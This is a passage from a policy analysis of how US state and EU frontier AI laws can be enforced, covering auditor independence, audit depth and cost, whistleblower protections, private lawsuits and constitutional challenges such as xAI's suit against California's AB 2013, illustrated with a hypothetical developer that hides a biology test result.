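| Embedded evaluators | No | None | By agreement with the developer | Depends on the agreement |

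A developer can narrow a voluntary review before it begins, as OpenAI did with the outside review of the Hugging Face attack. Brundage and colleagues describe this as normal. Companies usually grant non-public access through individually negotiated contracts, and they can heavily influence the timing, scope and publication of the work.

A pledge may become binding without a new law if Anthropic or OpenAI writes it into its framework under SB 53. If the pledge appears only in an essay or a social media post, only the ban on misleading statements applies.

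### Who chooses and pays the auditor

In Illinois, the developer will choose and pay its auditor and decide whether to rehire it. The best evidence on how much this matters comes from the Indian state of Gujarat, which required certain industrial plants to have private auditors measure their emissions. Each plant chose and paid its own auditor.

*Truth-telling by Third-party Auditors and the Response of Polluting Firms* (Duflo, Greenstone and colleagues, 2013) reports a two-year experiment, run with the state's environmental regulator, that tested an alternative on 473 plants. A randomly chosen control group stayed under the old system. For the other plants, the researchers assigned auditors at random and paid them a fixed fee from a central pool. Separate teams repeated a random share of the measurements to check whether the auditors had reported them correctly. In the second year, auditors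 also earned more for accurate readings.

Under the old system, auditors reported that 7 percent of plants exceeded the limit for particulate pollution, when 59 percent actually did. Many of the false readings fell just below the legal limit. Auditors under the new system were 80 percent less likely to report falsely that a plant complied. The plants responded by polluting less, probably because they could no longer count on a favorable report.

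The experiment changed several things at once, so it doesn't show how much of the improvement came from random assignment, central payment, repeat measurements or the bonus. Its auditors also reported a number that a second team could check by measuring the same chimney again. An auditor's opinion that Northfield "substantially complied" is much harder to check, so it is easier to slant in the client's favor without anyone being able to prove it. But a large accounting firm has more reputation to lose than the small firms that audited plants in Gujarat. I expect the same changes would improve AI audits too, though the improvement may be larger or smaller.

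Both the Illinois act and the criterion in SB 813 ban payment that depends on the audit's result. Brundage and colleagues consider such a ban necessary but insufficient, because an auditor may still believe that future work depends on a favorable report. They suggest that audit firms also avoid relying heavily on any one client. Other fields usually limit each client to 10 or 15 percent of a firm's yearly fees, but that limit would be hard to meet in frontier AI. If an audit firm worked only for the five companies that Stanford's critique expected SB 53 to cover, and each paid the same, every client would provide 20 percent of the firm's income.

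AB 1405 has the more detailed independence rules. An auditor may not review its own earlier work or assign anyone to the audit who held a relevant job at the audited company in the previous 12 months. An earlier version also barred auditors from taking a job with the company for 12 months after the audit. The final text bars them only from seeking or accepting one during the audit, so an auditor can give a developer a favorable report and apply for a job there as soon as the audit ends.

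The EU's Digital Services Act goes further for the largest online platforms, which must pay for an independent audit every year. Under Article 37, an audit firm may not have sold the platform related non-audit services in the previous 12 months, and it may not audit the same platform for more than 10 years in a row. A platform can remove confidential passages from the public report, but it must send the European Commission the complete version and its reasons for the removals. Requiring developers to send officials the complete report would be a useful amendment in Illinois, where the officials who might act on it see only what the developer leaves in.

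Illinois could also pay auditors from a central pool, as Gujarat did. Large developers there already pay proportional shares of the cost of administering the act. If five developers each needed a $1 million audit, and the state had a second firm repeat one audit a year, chosen at random, the total would be $6 million, or $1.2 million per developer. Lawmakers would have to amend the act, because it has developers hire their own auditors. The state would also need enough qualified firms without conflicts of interest to make random assignment meaningful.

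### How deep an audit goes

Brundage and colleagues propose four "AI Assurance Levels" (AALs) so that readers know how much to trust an auditor's conclusion. They describe their cost estimates as highly uncertain.

| Level | Time and access | What the auditor could find | What she could miss | Rough cost |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| AAL-1, limited | Usually weeks; outside use of the model and a few internal documents | Dangerous abilities that standard tests reveal; glaring gaps in documents | Gaps between documents and practice; any deliberate concealment | $300,000–$600,000 |
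| AAL-2, moderate | Months; partial access to the model's internals, sampled logs, staff interviews | Careless safety work; cherry-picked results | Problems outside the sample; sophisticated fraud | $1 million or more |
| AAL-3, high | Years; full access to models and decisions | Most concealment; undisclosed major training runs | Extremely sophisticated deception | Several million dollars a year |
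| AAL-4, very high | Continuous; tamper-evident records and unannounced inspections | Deliberate deception, including small hidden training runs | Entirely new methods of evasion | Several million dollars a year |

In January 2026 they considered AAL-1 achievable and expected AAL-2 to be achievable by mid-year. They recommended AAL-2 as a near-term goal for the most advanced developers. They thought AAL-3 might be possible in early 2027 and AAL-4 in late 2027, but only with large investments.

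An AAL-1 auditor would probably miss both of Northfield's problems, because she takes most of what the company tells her at face value. An AAL-2 auditor would check that the model she examines is the one the company released, which should expose the false claim that outside evaluators tested the final version. She would also read samples of the test logs, where she might find the fifth test.

How likely she is to find it depends on the size of the sample. Suppose Northfield gives her a list of *N* logs, of which *m* would reveal the missing test, and she reads *k* of them at random. The chance that she reads at least one of the revealing logs is

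1 − C(*N* − *m*, *k*) / C(*N*, *k*),

where C(*a*, *b*) is the number of ways to choose *b* items from *a*. For a list of 100 logs, the formula gives these results:

| Logs she reads | One revealing log | Five revealing logs |
|---|---|---|
| 10 | 10% | 42% |
| 20 | 20% | 68% |
| 50 | 50% | 97% |

A sensible auditor would do better than this by reading the biology logs first. But all the figures hold only if the revealing logs are on the list. If Northfield left them off, she could read all 100 and find nothing. To check whether the list is complete, she has to start from records that the testing team doesn't control. For example, the company's computing records might show a large job on a date for which she has no log, and she could ask what it was. AAL-2 includes access to such records, but tracking computing use well enough to rule out hidden work is still technically difficult.

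The Illinois act doesn't name a level of assurance. An auditor could plausibly argue that a right to all "reasonably necessary" materials supports an audit close to AAL-2. A developer that wants a cheaper and shallower audit could answer that checking compliance with a set of documents mostly requires reading them. The audit report must describe the auditor's methods, so an expert could estimate how thorough the audit was, but most readers would see only that the company had passed.

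### Cost, qualified people and secrecy

Cost is a weak objection for companies of this size. A $1 million audit would cost 0.2 percent of the revenue of a developer just above the Illinois threshold and 0.005 percent of Northfield's. But the maximum fine for a first missed audit is about the price of a moderate audit, so the fine alone gives a developer little reason to comply. The higher maximum for later violations is a better deterrent.

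Registration could cost small audit firms more than it costs developers. The California Senate Appropriations Committee's *AB 1405* (2025), which analyzed an earlier version of the bill, reported an estimate that the program would cost $5 million to $10 million a year to run. The final law allows fees that cover the agency's reasonable costs. If only 20 firms registered and fees had to cover $5 million, each would owe $250,000 a year, nearly the price of a small AAL-1 audit. The state could lower the fees by paying part of the cost from general funds, and the final version may cost less to run.

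The shortage of qualified auditors is more serious. Malackowski and Malackowski, who co-founded an AI assurance company and so have a commercial interest in the subject, write that the Illinois act "describes a profession that does not exist". Large accounting firms know how to check an organization against written controls but would have to add expertise in frontier models. Specialized evaluation groups have that expertise, but they mostly test models rather than certify compliance. Malackowski and Malackowski add that many of these groups have research ties with the developers, and believe the act forbids such ties. This reading seems too strong, because the act bars a financial interest in the other party, which a research partnership does not always create.

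The California Chamber of Commerce made a related argument against AB 1405. According to Citizen Portal, its representative told lawmakers that the bill was premature because the field lacked objective standards, and that a registry without them would produce audits of questionable quality. The field does lack objective standards, but waiting may not help, since auditors and developers have little reason to agree on standards for audits that nobody has to undergo.

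Brundage and colleagues propose that a lead auditor take responsibility for the whole audit and subcontract specialists in fields such as biosecurity. They also propose training academic researchers and accrediting auditors under an oversight body modeled on the Public Company Accounting Oversight Board, which inspects the auditors of US public companies. Because fear of lawsuits could keep good firms away, they would give limited legal protection to auditors who follow best practices. The Illinois act contains no such protection, and its penalties apply only to developers, so any liability for a careless audit report would have to come from other law.

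Developers also have good reason to worry about secrecy. An auditor with copies of model weights or detailed biology results would be an attractive target for thieves. Illinois lets a developer require auditors to work on its premises, and restrict how they take notes and copy or remove documents. Companies already share secrets with financial auditors and potential buyers under similar conditions. Software that lets each side protect its own data may also help, but Brundage and colleagues report that Anthropic and the UK AI Security Institute had so far tried one such system only on small models not in commercial use.

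These restrictions can weaken the audit. If the auditor can't keep notes or copies, nobody can later check how she reached her conclusion, and she may be unable to defend it if the developer disputes it. The restrictions could also conflict with AB 1405's 10-year record-keeping rule if a firm wanted to use one audit for both states. The developer could solve this by storing her working papers in a sealed archive that it could not alter and that a second auditor could open.

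### False comfort

A clean report can also leave the public worse informed if readers think it covers more than it does. Brundage and colleagues warn that an auditor can be right about the system she examined and still give a misleading picture of the company. She might test the main public product while a more dangerous internal model runs with fewer safeguards, or examine a system whose filters the company relaxes a week later. If she concludes at AAL-1 that she found no evidence of a danger during three weeks of testing, the public could hear that "auditors found the model safe".

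A clean audit could also be useful evidence in court for a developer that relies on the good-faith exception. That seems fair if the auditor saw everything, but much less fair if the company kept the fifth test off her list. Once an auditor has told Northfield that its statement about biological risk is wrong, however, the company can hardly repeat it in good faith, whatever the auditor does with the finding.

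Yearly audits also go out of date quickly. An audit of OpenAI finished in May 2026 would have missed three major releases by the autumn. Brundage and colleagues propose that each conclusion list the conditions on which it depends, such as the model version and safety settings, and lapse when one of them changes materially. They concede that there is no agreed standard for how large a change must be to count as material. Until there is one, a yearly audit is better suited to slower-moving questions, such as whether a developer keeps complete test logs and lets its safety staff correct a draft, than to whether its newest model is safe.

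## Who may act when a disclosure is false or incomplete?

Suppose Northfield's auditor finds the fifth biology test and tells the company its transparency report is misleading, but the company refuses to correct it. Any further action depends on who else learns about the test and what they are allowed to do.

Legal standing is the right to bring a matter to court. People who call for "auditors with standing" sometimes want less than that, such as official recognition with a right to see a developer's records, or a right or duty to report findings to the authorities. An auditor can have any of these powers without the others.

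| Law | Recognition and access | Reporting findings to the authorities | Right to sue |
|---|---|---|---|
| SB 53 | None | No special right or duty | None |
| California's AB 1405 and SB 813 | Registration or state designation; access only by agreement | No duty to report a developer's breach | None |
| RAISE Act | None | No special right or duty | None |
| Illinois act | Legal right of access, no official recognition | None; the developer sends a redacted report | None |
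| EU AI Act | Both, for experts whom the Commission appoints to evaluate a model | Appointed experts report to the Commission | None |

The Illinois General Assembly gave auditors no way to report a finding outside the company. An auditor who sent the missing test log to the Attorney General could breach the confidentiality terms that the developer may impose. The Attorney General would learn of the omission from the redacted audit report only if the finding was still in the report after drafting.

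MultiState's *New York Finalizes AI Safety Law After Last-Minute Negotiations* lists third-party review and a ban on firing employees who flag risks among the main requirements of New York's original bill. That bill also gave the Attorney General access to unredacted safety protocols. The final act has no section on auditors or whistleblowers, and developers report to the office in the Department of Financial Services instead of the Attorney General.

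An auditor could use the channel that all three states provide for the public to report critical safety incidents. But a misleading report is not in itself such an incident, and officials must review reports from developers but only "may" review those from the public.

### One office decides

Under SB 53, a suit for the penalty may be "brought only by the Attorney General". Illinois also gives this power "exclusively" to its Attorney General. The New York State Senate gave the power to the state's Attorney General and ruled out private suits under the act.

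There is a good reason to leave enforcement to a single office in each state. No court has yet settled what "misleading" means in these acts, and private plaintiffs could argue for many conflicting interpretations at once. A single office can choose a clear case first, ignore trivial errors and treat competing developers alike. That consistency holds only within a state, however. Levi, Ridgway and colleagues (2026), in *Illinois Enacts AI Safety Law*, describe an "emerging patchwork" of state AI laws, and three attorneys general could interpret the same words differently.

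Enforcement depends on the budget, expertise and politics of the attorney general's office. The title page of the California Attorney General's complaint against OpenAI lists eight lawyers besides Bonta. Developers' fees in New York and Illinois pay for administering the acts, but neither act reserves any of that money for lawsuits. California's SB 53 charges no fee. Illinois puts the penalties it wins into a fund connected with the Attorney General's office, but those penalties can't help pay for the first case. The office also needs people who can read test logs, and developers can usually pay them more.

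Voters elect the attorney general in all three states, and a new one may have other priorities. In California, the AI industry's economic importance also puts pressure on the attorney general. The Los Angeles Times cites a finding that the state attracted $366 billion in AI-related venture capital in 2026, half of it linked to OpenAI and Anthropic. According to budget projections, this money helped turn the state's deficit into a surplus. The pressure did not stop Attorney General Bonta from suing OpenAI. But if an attorney general decides not to act on a complaint such as the Midas Project's, the group that filed it generally can't ask a court to compel action.

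General laws give more officials the power to act. Reuters' *California takes OpenAI to court over rogue AI behaviour* reports that multiple attorneys general are investigating breaches tied to OpenAI's models, and that eight states sued the company in October over harm to ChatGPT users. Action News Jax reports that Florida has also sued OpenAI, alleging that it concealed serious risks. In California, district attorneys and some city attorneys can also sue under the Unfair Competition Law. SB 53 overrides new local rules about catastrophic risk, but that clause doesn't mention local prosecutors who enforce a state law.

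### What employees can do

SB 53 protects "covered employees", whose job is to assess, manage or address the risk of critical safety incidents. That clearly includes the head of Northfield's biology testing. It may not include the writer who drafted the system card, or an engineer who came across the fifth result by chance.

This gap matters less for false disclosures, because California's general whistleblower statute, Labor Code section 1102.5, protects any employee who tells a government agency about what she reasonably believes is a violation of law. The California Legislature expressly preserved that protection for employees outside SB 53's definition. Since a materially misleading transparency report violates SB 53, the writer is protected if she reports it. If she believes instead that Northfield's safeguards are dangerously weak but break no law, she has much less protection, because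 SB 53 protects only covered employees who report such a danger.

| | Who has protection | Where they can report |
|---|---|---|
| SB 53 | Covered employees | Attorney General, a federal authority, a manager with authority over them, or a covered colleague who can investigate or correct the problem |
| Illinois act | Covered employees; any employee who discloses a violation of the act | The same places and the state's emergency management agency; for violations, no recipient specified |
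| New York's general labor law | Employees and many individual contractors | A supervisor or public body |
| EU Whistleblower Directive | Workers, including contractors | The company or the authorities; the public in limited cases |

SB 53's list of recipients omits the Office of Emergency Services, which receives incident reports, so an employee who wrote to that office would have to rely on the general statute. Neither law clearly protects someone who goes to a newspaper. Illinois might, because its amended Whistleblower Act protects anyone who discloses a violation in good faith and doesn't specify who must receive the disclosure. A court could limit this protection, since the older parts of the amended section mostly name particular recipients. The EU directive would protect the outside biologist whom Northfield hired to run the fifth test, and New York's labor law probably would too,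 but SB 53 would not.

A large developer in California must also run an internal channel for anonymous reports. It must send monthly updates to the person who reported a problem and share the reports with its officers and directors every quarter, leaving out any director accused in a report. Like an auditor's warning, such a report would weaken the developer's later claim of good faith.

Lawyers describe the remedies for retaliation differently. Latham & Watkins' *California Assumes Role as Lead US Regulator of AI* describes a private right of action in which the company may have to pay a successful employee's legal fees. According to Regulatory Oversight's *California Charts the Frontier With First Law Setting Reporting and Compliance Requirements* (2025), relief is limited to injunctions (court orders to do or stop something) and attorneys' fees. That fairly describes the remedies SB 53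 itself lists, but the act also makes them "cumulative" with remedies under other state laws, and an employee can seek lost wages under the general statute. The injunction is unusually strong because a judge can grant it on reasonable cause to believe that retaliation occurred and must consider whether other employees would be afraid to speak, and an appeal does not automatically suspend it.

These protections cover the employee's job, but she cannot sue Northfield over the misleading report, and the Attorney General does not have to act on what she sends him. From January 2027, he must publish a yearly summary of the employee reports he has reviewed, with names and company secrets removed, so outsiders may at least see whether employees are reporting to him.

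### Complaints and alerts in the EU

Under Article 89 of the AI Act, a company that builds an AI system on someone else's model may file a complaint with the AI Office. The complaint must include the facts, the provision the company believes the model's developer broke, and the reasons for that belief.

A company that builds products on a developer's model is well placed to notice a false claim. Suppose a software firm sells a laboratory assistant that runs on Northfield's model. The firm receives technical documentation that customers never see, and it watches the model answer thousands of questions from scientists. If the documentation describes a safeguard that fails every week, the firm can compare the description with what it observes. Shen and colleagues make a similar point about training data, where consumers, data workers or vendors who know that a disclosure is wrong may have to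 push for it to be checked. But the firm depends on Northfield for access and prices, so it may prefer to complain privately or change suppliers.

Article 90 gives a different power to the scientific panel, a group of independent experts who advise the AI Office. The panel can issue a "qualified alert" if it suspects that a model poses a concrete, identifiable risk at EU level or should count as a model with systemic risk. A false statement alone is not grounds for an alert, so the panel would have to point to the danger that the statement conceals. If the panel lacks the facts, it can ask the Commission to request information from the developer.

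Both routes lead to the Commission, which can choose whether to investigate. Ordinary users and researchers have no right to complain under Article 89. But the AI Act is on the list of EU laws that approved consumer organizations can enforce through collective lawsuits. Such an organization would have to show harm to consumers' interests, which is difficult when the false answer went only to a regulator.

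### Could customers use California's Unfair Competition Law?

The state can base an "unlawful" practices claim under the Unfair Competition Law on a breach of SB 53. A customer might be able to do the same, though she can't recover SB 53's penalty. In *Stop Youth Addiction v. Lucky Stores* (1998), the California Supreme Court let a private company sue a supermarket chain this way for allegedly selling cigarettes to minors, although the criminal law on those sales gave private parties no right to sue. A year later, in *Cel-Tech v. Los Angeles Cellular*, the same court added that nobody can use the Unfair Competition Law to bring a suit that another statute actually bars.

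Whether SB 53 bars a private suit under the Unfair Competition Law depends on the word "only" in the clause restricting who may recover "a civil penalty described in this section". A private plaintiff can't recover civil penalties under the Unfair Competition Law anyway, but she can ask for an injunction and for restitution, meaning the return of money she paid. SB 53 also provides that its duties "do not limit any rights or remedies under existing law", and California's lawmakers did not include the kind of ban on private suits found in New York and Illinois.

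California's consumer privacy act of 2018 provides that nothing in it may serve as the basis for a private right of action under any other law. SB 53 has no such sentence, though lawmakers knew how to write one. Northfield would answer that lawmakers who let only one office enforce these vague duties can't have wanted every customer to sue over them. That is a reasonable argument about purpose, but the text favors the customer. No court is known to have decided the question.

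She may not need SB 53 at all, because she could instead allege a "fraudulent" practice under the same law.

### Lost money and concrete injury

A private plaintiff's larger problem is standing. She can sue only if she has "lost money or property" because of the unfair practice. California's voters added this requirement in 2004, after a few lawyers sued large numbers of small businesses over minor violations and offered to settle for cash.

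In *Kwikset v. Superior Court* (2011), the California Supreme Court held that people who bought locks labeled "Made in U.S.A." had lost money if they would not have bought them without the false label. The same reasoning could help some of Northfield's customers but not most people at risk:

| Person | Has she lost money or property? |
|---|---|
| A hospital manager who read that outsiders had tested the final model and bought access for that reason | Probably |
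| A subscriber who never saw the system card | Probably not |
| A resident who fears a biological attack | No |
| A watchdog group that spent staff time countering the false claim | Possibly |

A plaintiff who claims deception must have relied on the deceptive disclosure, and few customers read system cards. If the hospital paid $500,000 for a year's access, it might recover only the difference between that price and what the model was worth to it, because it did use the model.

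The watchdog group is a more promising plaintiff. In *California Medical Association v. Aetna* (2023), the California Supreme Court held that an organization can meet the requirement if an unfair practice threatens its existing mission and it spends resources responding, not counting the costs of the lawsuit. A group such as the Midas Project could try to rely on this, but a developer would reply that the group reads system cards anyway.

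Federal courts also require a concrete injury. In *TransUnion v. Ramirez* (2021), a credit reporting company had marked people's files with a warning that their names might match a government list of terrorists and drug traffickers. The US Supreme Court held that the 1,853 class members whose misleading reports had been sent to businesses could sue for damages over those reports. The other 6,332 could not, because nobody outside the company had seen their warnings during the period at issue, and neither the false entry nor the risk that someone might see it was enough.

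That is a serious obstacle for claims about catastrophic risk. A resident who claims that Northfield's silence raised her chance of dying in an attack can show only a risk, which can't by itself support damages but could support an injunction if the danger were imminent and substantial. A claim that the public was denied information it was entitled to is also uncertain, since the court looked for real consequences of not having the information.

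California's courts don't apply the federal test of concrete injury, so a suit can proceed there if the plaintiff has lost money or property. Companies can move many large class actions to federal court, but if the judge there finds no concrete injury, the case normally goes back to state court.

New York similarly lets private parties sue over deceptive business practices, but only the Attorney General may sue over unfair or abusive ones, under amendments signed in March 2026, according to Hinshaw's *Governor Hochul Signs Chapter Amendment* (2026). A customer injured by a false safety claim could therefore sue under consumer law, since the RAISE Act leaves existing remedies in place.

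### Shareholders

Investors in a listed developer can bring their own claims under Rule 10b-5. They must show that the company knowingly or recklessly made a material misstatement, that they bought or sold shares in reliance on it, and that they lost money when the truth came out. For widely traded shares, courts presume that investors relied on the market price, which reflects what companies say publicly, so a shareholder need not have read the system card.

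Securities claims can involve far more money than SB 53's penalty. Suppose Northfield is listed, investors buy 10 million of its shares after the false report, and the price falls by $20 when a newspaper reveals the fifth test. If they still hold the shares and the revelation caused the whole fall, they have lost $200 million, 200 times California's maximum penalty for one violation. SB 53 excludes a fall in share value from its definition of property damage, but this exclusion only stops a market crash from counting as a catastrophe and doesn't block securities claims.

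However, these suits compensate investors for financial losses, so investors can't claim anything for a dangerous omission that doesn't affect the share price. The company also pays much of any settlement, so people who still own its shares bear part of the cost. Federal law requires investors to present facts that strongly suggest knowledge or recklessness, usually before they can obtain internal documents, so they would need a leak or a public investigation to get started. The SEC can sue without having bought any shares, but it also acts to protect investors.

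### Suing on the state's behalf

Lawmakers could let private people sue for SB 53's penalty and keep a share. The federal False Claims Act allows this when someone cheats the government out of money. An insider files the suit in secret, and the government investigates and decides whether to take it over. If the suit succeeds, the insider usually receives 15 to 25 percent of the money if the government took over and 25 to 30 percent if it did not. The US Department of Justice reported 979 such suits in the 2024 fiscal year. The government recovered $2.9 billion under the act that year, including more than $2.4 billion from these and earlier insider suits.

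The False Claims Act could already apply if Northfield lied about safety to win a federal contract, but it would not cover a false system card that had nothing to do with a payment. A new law could cover that card, and its plaintiffs would not need an injury of their own. The Supreme Court held in 2000 that someone who sues under the existing act has standing because the government has assigned her part of its claim.

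This would reduce the dependence on one office, but the incentives depend on the size of the penalty. Let *F* be the penalty, *s* the plaintiff's share, *C* her legal costs and *p* her chance of winning. If the developer must pay her costs when she wins, the suit is worth bringing when

*psF* > (1 − *p*)*C*, or *p* > *C*/(*C* + *sF*).

An insider who would bear $600,000 in costs if she lost and receive 30 percent of a $1 million penalty if she won needs better than a two-in-three chance of winning to come out ahead. Few insiders would risk a career for those odds. If a court instead counted each day of Northfield's 90-day falsehood as a separate violation, her share could reach $27 million, and a suit with a 3 percent chance of winning would be worth filing. The same law could therefore attract almost no suits or many weak ones, depending on how courts count violations, which SB 53 leaves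 open.

Weak suits cost money even when they fail. A developer might settle a weak claim to keep outsiders from reading its internal messages, and its lawyers would advise staff to put less in writing. California has some experience with this. Since 2004, its Private Attorneys General Act has let workers sue for the state's penalties under labor law. After years of complaints from employers, lawmakers revised it in 2024 to cap many penalties and make violations easier to correct, while raising workers' share of the penalties from 25 to 35 percent.

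A law for AI could limit the right to sue to people with inside knowledge and let the Attorney General dismiss weak cases. The False Claims Act has versions of both limits. Its restriction on suits based on public information would probably bar the Midas Project, which found the missing risk tiers in published documents. That may be acceptable, since anyone can report a public discrepancy to the Attorney General, while only an insider can reveal the fifth test. But if the state paid rewards for useful tips, it would get much of the same information with fewer lawsuits.

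### Requiring auditors to report

US securities law gives auditors of public companies a duty to report, under section 10A of the Securities Exchange Act. It works in stages, which a frontier AI law could copy:

1. The auditor finds signs of an illegal act and tells management and the board's audit committee.
2. If the act materially affects the accounts and management fails to correct it, the auditor may have to report formally to the full board.
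3. The board must notify the SEC within one business day and give the auditor a copy of the notice.
4. If the copy does not arrive in time, the auditor must send her report to the SEC herself within another business day. She must do so even if she resigns.

At Northfield, the auditor would first ask the company to correct its summary. The Attorney General would hear about it only if the company and then its board refused. Section 10A also protects auditors from private lawsuits over what they write in such a report, and an AI law would need to offer the same protection. Illinois lawmakers would also have to override the confidentiality terms that a developer may impose.

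The main objection is that staff will be less candid with an auditor who may have to report them. An engineer who now volunteers that one result "looked bad" might wait for a written question and answer it with a lawyer present. Some auditors might report every doubtful sentence for fear of being punished for silence, and others might avoid calling anything serious so they can keep the client. Legal advice and insurance would add to the price of an audit, and a small audit firm might refuse the work.

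Experience with section 10A suggests that too few reports are a greater danger than too many. In 2003 the US Government Accountability Office found that the SEC had received only about 30 section 10A reports in more than seven years, a period that included several large accounting scandals. The number may be low partly because companies corrected problems once auditors threatened to report them, which would be a success that the count doesn't capture. Auditors may also have avoided looking too closely at paying clients.

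The loss of candor is a real drawback, but a smaller one in a mandatory audit, where the developer must hand over the necessary records even if its staff dislike the auditor. The stages also allow for honest mistakes, because a company that corrects its report is not referred to the Attorney General. In Illinois, a narrow duty that applies only when the board refuses to correct a material falsehood seems worth the loss of candor. It also seems a better first reform than letting private parties sue for the penalty, since it sends the evidence to an office that can already sue.

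Embedded evaluators need different treatment because developers invite them in voluntarily and could stop doing so if the law required evaluators to report. A law could instead void any contract term that forbids evaluators from telling the authorities about a serious danger, and let them decide whether to report it.

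## On what grounds could courts block these duties?

A data schedule, an audit or a duty to report helps enforce a disclosure duty only if that duty is valid. A developer can ask a court to block the law instead of arguing that it has complied.

If a US legislature requires developers to describe their safety tests "adequately", they can object that the word is too vague. If it requires every result and the method behind it, they can object that the state is forcing them to speak and to give away trade secrets. A change that answers one objection may strengthen the other. But courts have so far been more willing to accept demands for precise facts than demands for opinions, which reduces the conflict.

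### xAI's suit against AB 2013

The AI company xAI sued California Attorney General Rob Bonta on December 29, 2025, three days before the first training-data summaries were due under AB 2013. According to Law360's *XAI Seeks To Block Calif. GenAI Training Data Disclosure Law*, the company relied on the takings clause, the First Amendment and the due process clause of the US Constitution. It also asked for a preliminary injunction, which would stop the state from enforcing the law against it during the case. To get one, xAI had to show that it would probably win.

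On March 4, 2026, Judge Jesus Bernal refused xAI's request to block California's AI training data law. He found that xAI had standing because the state had not ruled out enforcing the law against it, according to PPC Land's *Court denies xAI's bid to block California AI training data law*. By the same reasoning, a developer could probably challenge SB 53 without first breaking it.

**Trade secrets.** The government may not take private property without just compensation, and trade secrets can be property. xAI argued that AB 2013 "hands competitors a roadmap" to its models. California answered that xAI had not identified a specific secret it would have to publish. Bernal accepted that training datasets could in principle be trade secrets, but he found xAI's claims "generalized" and "abstract", according to Mondaq's *When Courts Become The Regulator*. xAI had not shown how its datasets differed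 from its competitors' in ways that deserve protection, though it can still try to prove this later with better evidence.

**Compelled speech.** The First Amendment limits the government's power to compel speech as well as to silence it. xAI claimed that California wanted to influence its models' opinions by exposing "biased" training data. The state called the summaries factual product information that helps people compare AI systems. Bernal largely agreed with the state, as shown by the long extracts from the ruling in The Volokh Conspiracy's *California AI Model Training Disclosure Law Likely Doesn't Violate First Amendment* (2026). The remark about bias came from a labor federation that supported the bill, not from its text or any legislator. A customer might also have nonpolitical reasons for wanting to know whether a model learned from medical data. But Bernal saw "a distinct possibility"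 that xAI would eventually win this claim.

**Vagueness.** xAI argued that the law doesn't define "dataset" or "data point", and that its list of topics is open-ended, so nobody can know what else a summary must contain. Bernal answered that "high-level summary" might be unclear alone, but that the law follows it with a precise list. He also noted that xAI had used "dataset" without difficulty throughout its own complaint. He left some questions for later, including whether "training" data and "development" data mean the same thing.

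xAI's trade-secret and vagueness claims are hard to argue together, because the less clear it is what AB 2013 requires, the harder it is to prove that it requires disclosing a secret. xAI's best reply is that a cautious company might disclose too much because it can't tell where the duty ends.

*xAI's Challenge to California's AI Training Data Transparency Law (AB2013)* (Sokhansanj, 2026), a commentary on the case, argues that xAI's claim becomes much weaker if the Attorney General accepts the general summaries that OpenAI and Anthropic have posted. This gives California a reason to interpret its own law narrowly. But if its lawyers persuade the court that AB 2013 requires only high-level descriptions, the Attorney General will find it harder to argue later that a thin summary breaks the law. He could still object when a company has to disclose whether something is true and says only that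 it "may" be, since a plain yes or no would reveal no trade secret in most cases.

xAI appealed to the Ninth Circuit, the federal appeals court that covers California, and called the ruling "flawed from top to bottom", according to *X.AI Urges 9th Circ. To Block Calif. AI Data Disclosure Law* (Moreno, 2026). California replied in July that the law served "an important governmental interest" in transparency, as Weld (2026), in *Calif. Tells 9th Circ. AI Disclosure Law Helps Consumers*, reported. The judges heard the appeal on November 18 and seemed skeptical of xAI, according to Atkins (2026), in *9th Circ. Doubts XAI's Challenge To Calif.'s AI Disclosure Law*. Judge Danielle Forrest also pressed the state's lawyer on where its power to demand information ends.

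The court had not published a decision by November 28, according to Popular AI's *Can California force AI companies to reveal their training data?* (2026). Bernal has paused his own proceedings in the meantime, and AB 2013 remains in force. A win for California would not end the case, because the appeal concerns only the temporary order.

### How courts judge compelled speech

The result of a compelled-speech case depends heavily on which of three tests the court applies.

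| Test | Typical use | What the state must show |
|---|---|---|
| *Zauderer* | Factual, uncontroversial commercial disclosures | The duty reasonably serves a legitimate purpose and isn't unduly burdensome |
| Intermediate scrutiny | Other commercial speech | The duty directly advances a substantial interest and isn't broader than necessary |
| Strict scrutiny | Most noncommercial speech | The duty serves a compelling interest and is narrowly tailored to it |

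The lenient test comes from *Zauderer v. Office of Disciplinary Counsel* (1985). An Ohio lawyer had advertised that clients who lost would owe no legal fees, without mentioning that they might still owe court costs. The Supreme Court let the state require him to add this because he had little interest in withholding a plain fact about his own services.

Bernal thought AB 2013 might well meet this test but applied intermediate scrutiny instead, because the Supreme Court has seldom used *Zauderer* outside cases about misleading advertising. Legal Advocates for Safe Science & Technology (2026), a nonprofit that filed a brief supporting California, wants the Ninth Circuit to use the lenient test and compares AB 2013 to an ingredient label. xAI wants *Zauderer* limited to preventing deception in advertising, or to speech that proposes a sale. Sokhansanj warns that this limit would also threaten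 SB 53, the RAISE Act and many ordinary disclosure rules in finance, health and environmental law.

In *X Corp. v. Bonta* (2024), the Ninth Circuit found parts of a California disclosure law probably unconstitutional. Those parts required large social networks to report to the Attorney General how they defined and moderated categories such as hate speech, extremism and disinformation. X had challenged them, with support from the U.S. Chamber of Commerce (2024). The court applied strict scrutiny because it considered a platform's definition of hate speech an opinion on a political controversy, and thought describing that opinion to the state was not much like advertising a service. It suggested that California could have asked for less, such as whether a platform moderates a category at all.

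In November 2026, the Ninth Circuit made a similar distinction between two California climate laws in *Chamber of Commerce v. Sanchez*. SB 253 requires large companies to report greenhouse gas emissions, and SB 261 requires them to report the financial risks they face from climate change.

The court let California continue to require a company to report emissions from its own operations and from the energy it buys. These are facts about the company that matter to investors, and reporting them doesn't require it, in the opinion's words, to "assign moral significance to its emissions" (quoted in WilmerHale's *Ninth Circuit Allows SB 253 Scope 1 and 2 Reporting to Proceed*, 2026). The court applied strict scrutiny to the duty to report emissions from suppliers and customers, which the company doesn't control, and found that the duty would probably fail. It reached the same conclusion about the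 climate-risk reports. According to Morrison Foerster's *Ninth Circuit Leaves Core California Emissions Disclosures in Place* (2026), those reports would have required companies to predict future laws, lawsuits and damage to their reputations, and to judge how climate change should influence their business.

One of the three judges, Mark Bennett, would have blocked both laws. He argued that emissions figures don't become commercial speech merely because investors might find them useful, according to National Law Review's *Ninth Circuit Limits California Climate Disclosure Laws*. The majority's distinction makes factual AI disclosure duties easier to defend, but a larger panel of the Ninth Circuit or the Supreme Court could still reject it.

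### Four AI disclosures, from fact to opinion

No court has decided how these tests apply to frontier AI safety disclosures, so the table below is an analysis based on *X Corp.* and *Sanchez*.

| What Northfield must disclose | Likely treatment | Why |
|---|---|---|
| The incident happened on March 3 | *Zauderer* or intermediate scrutiny; probably valid | A plain fact about its own operations |
| The model completed an attack in 3 of 10 attempts | *Zauderer* or intermediate scrutiny; probably valid | A measured result, though experts may dispute what it means |
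| The model is "Tier 2" for loss of control | Uncertain | Part test result, part prediction |
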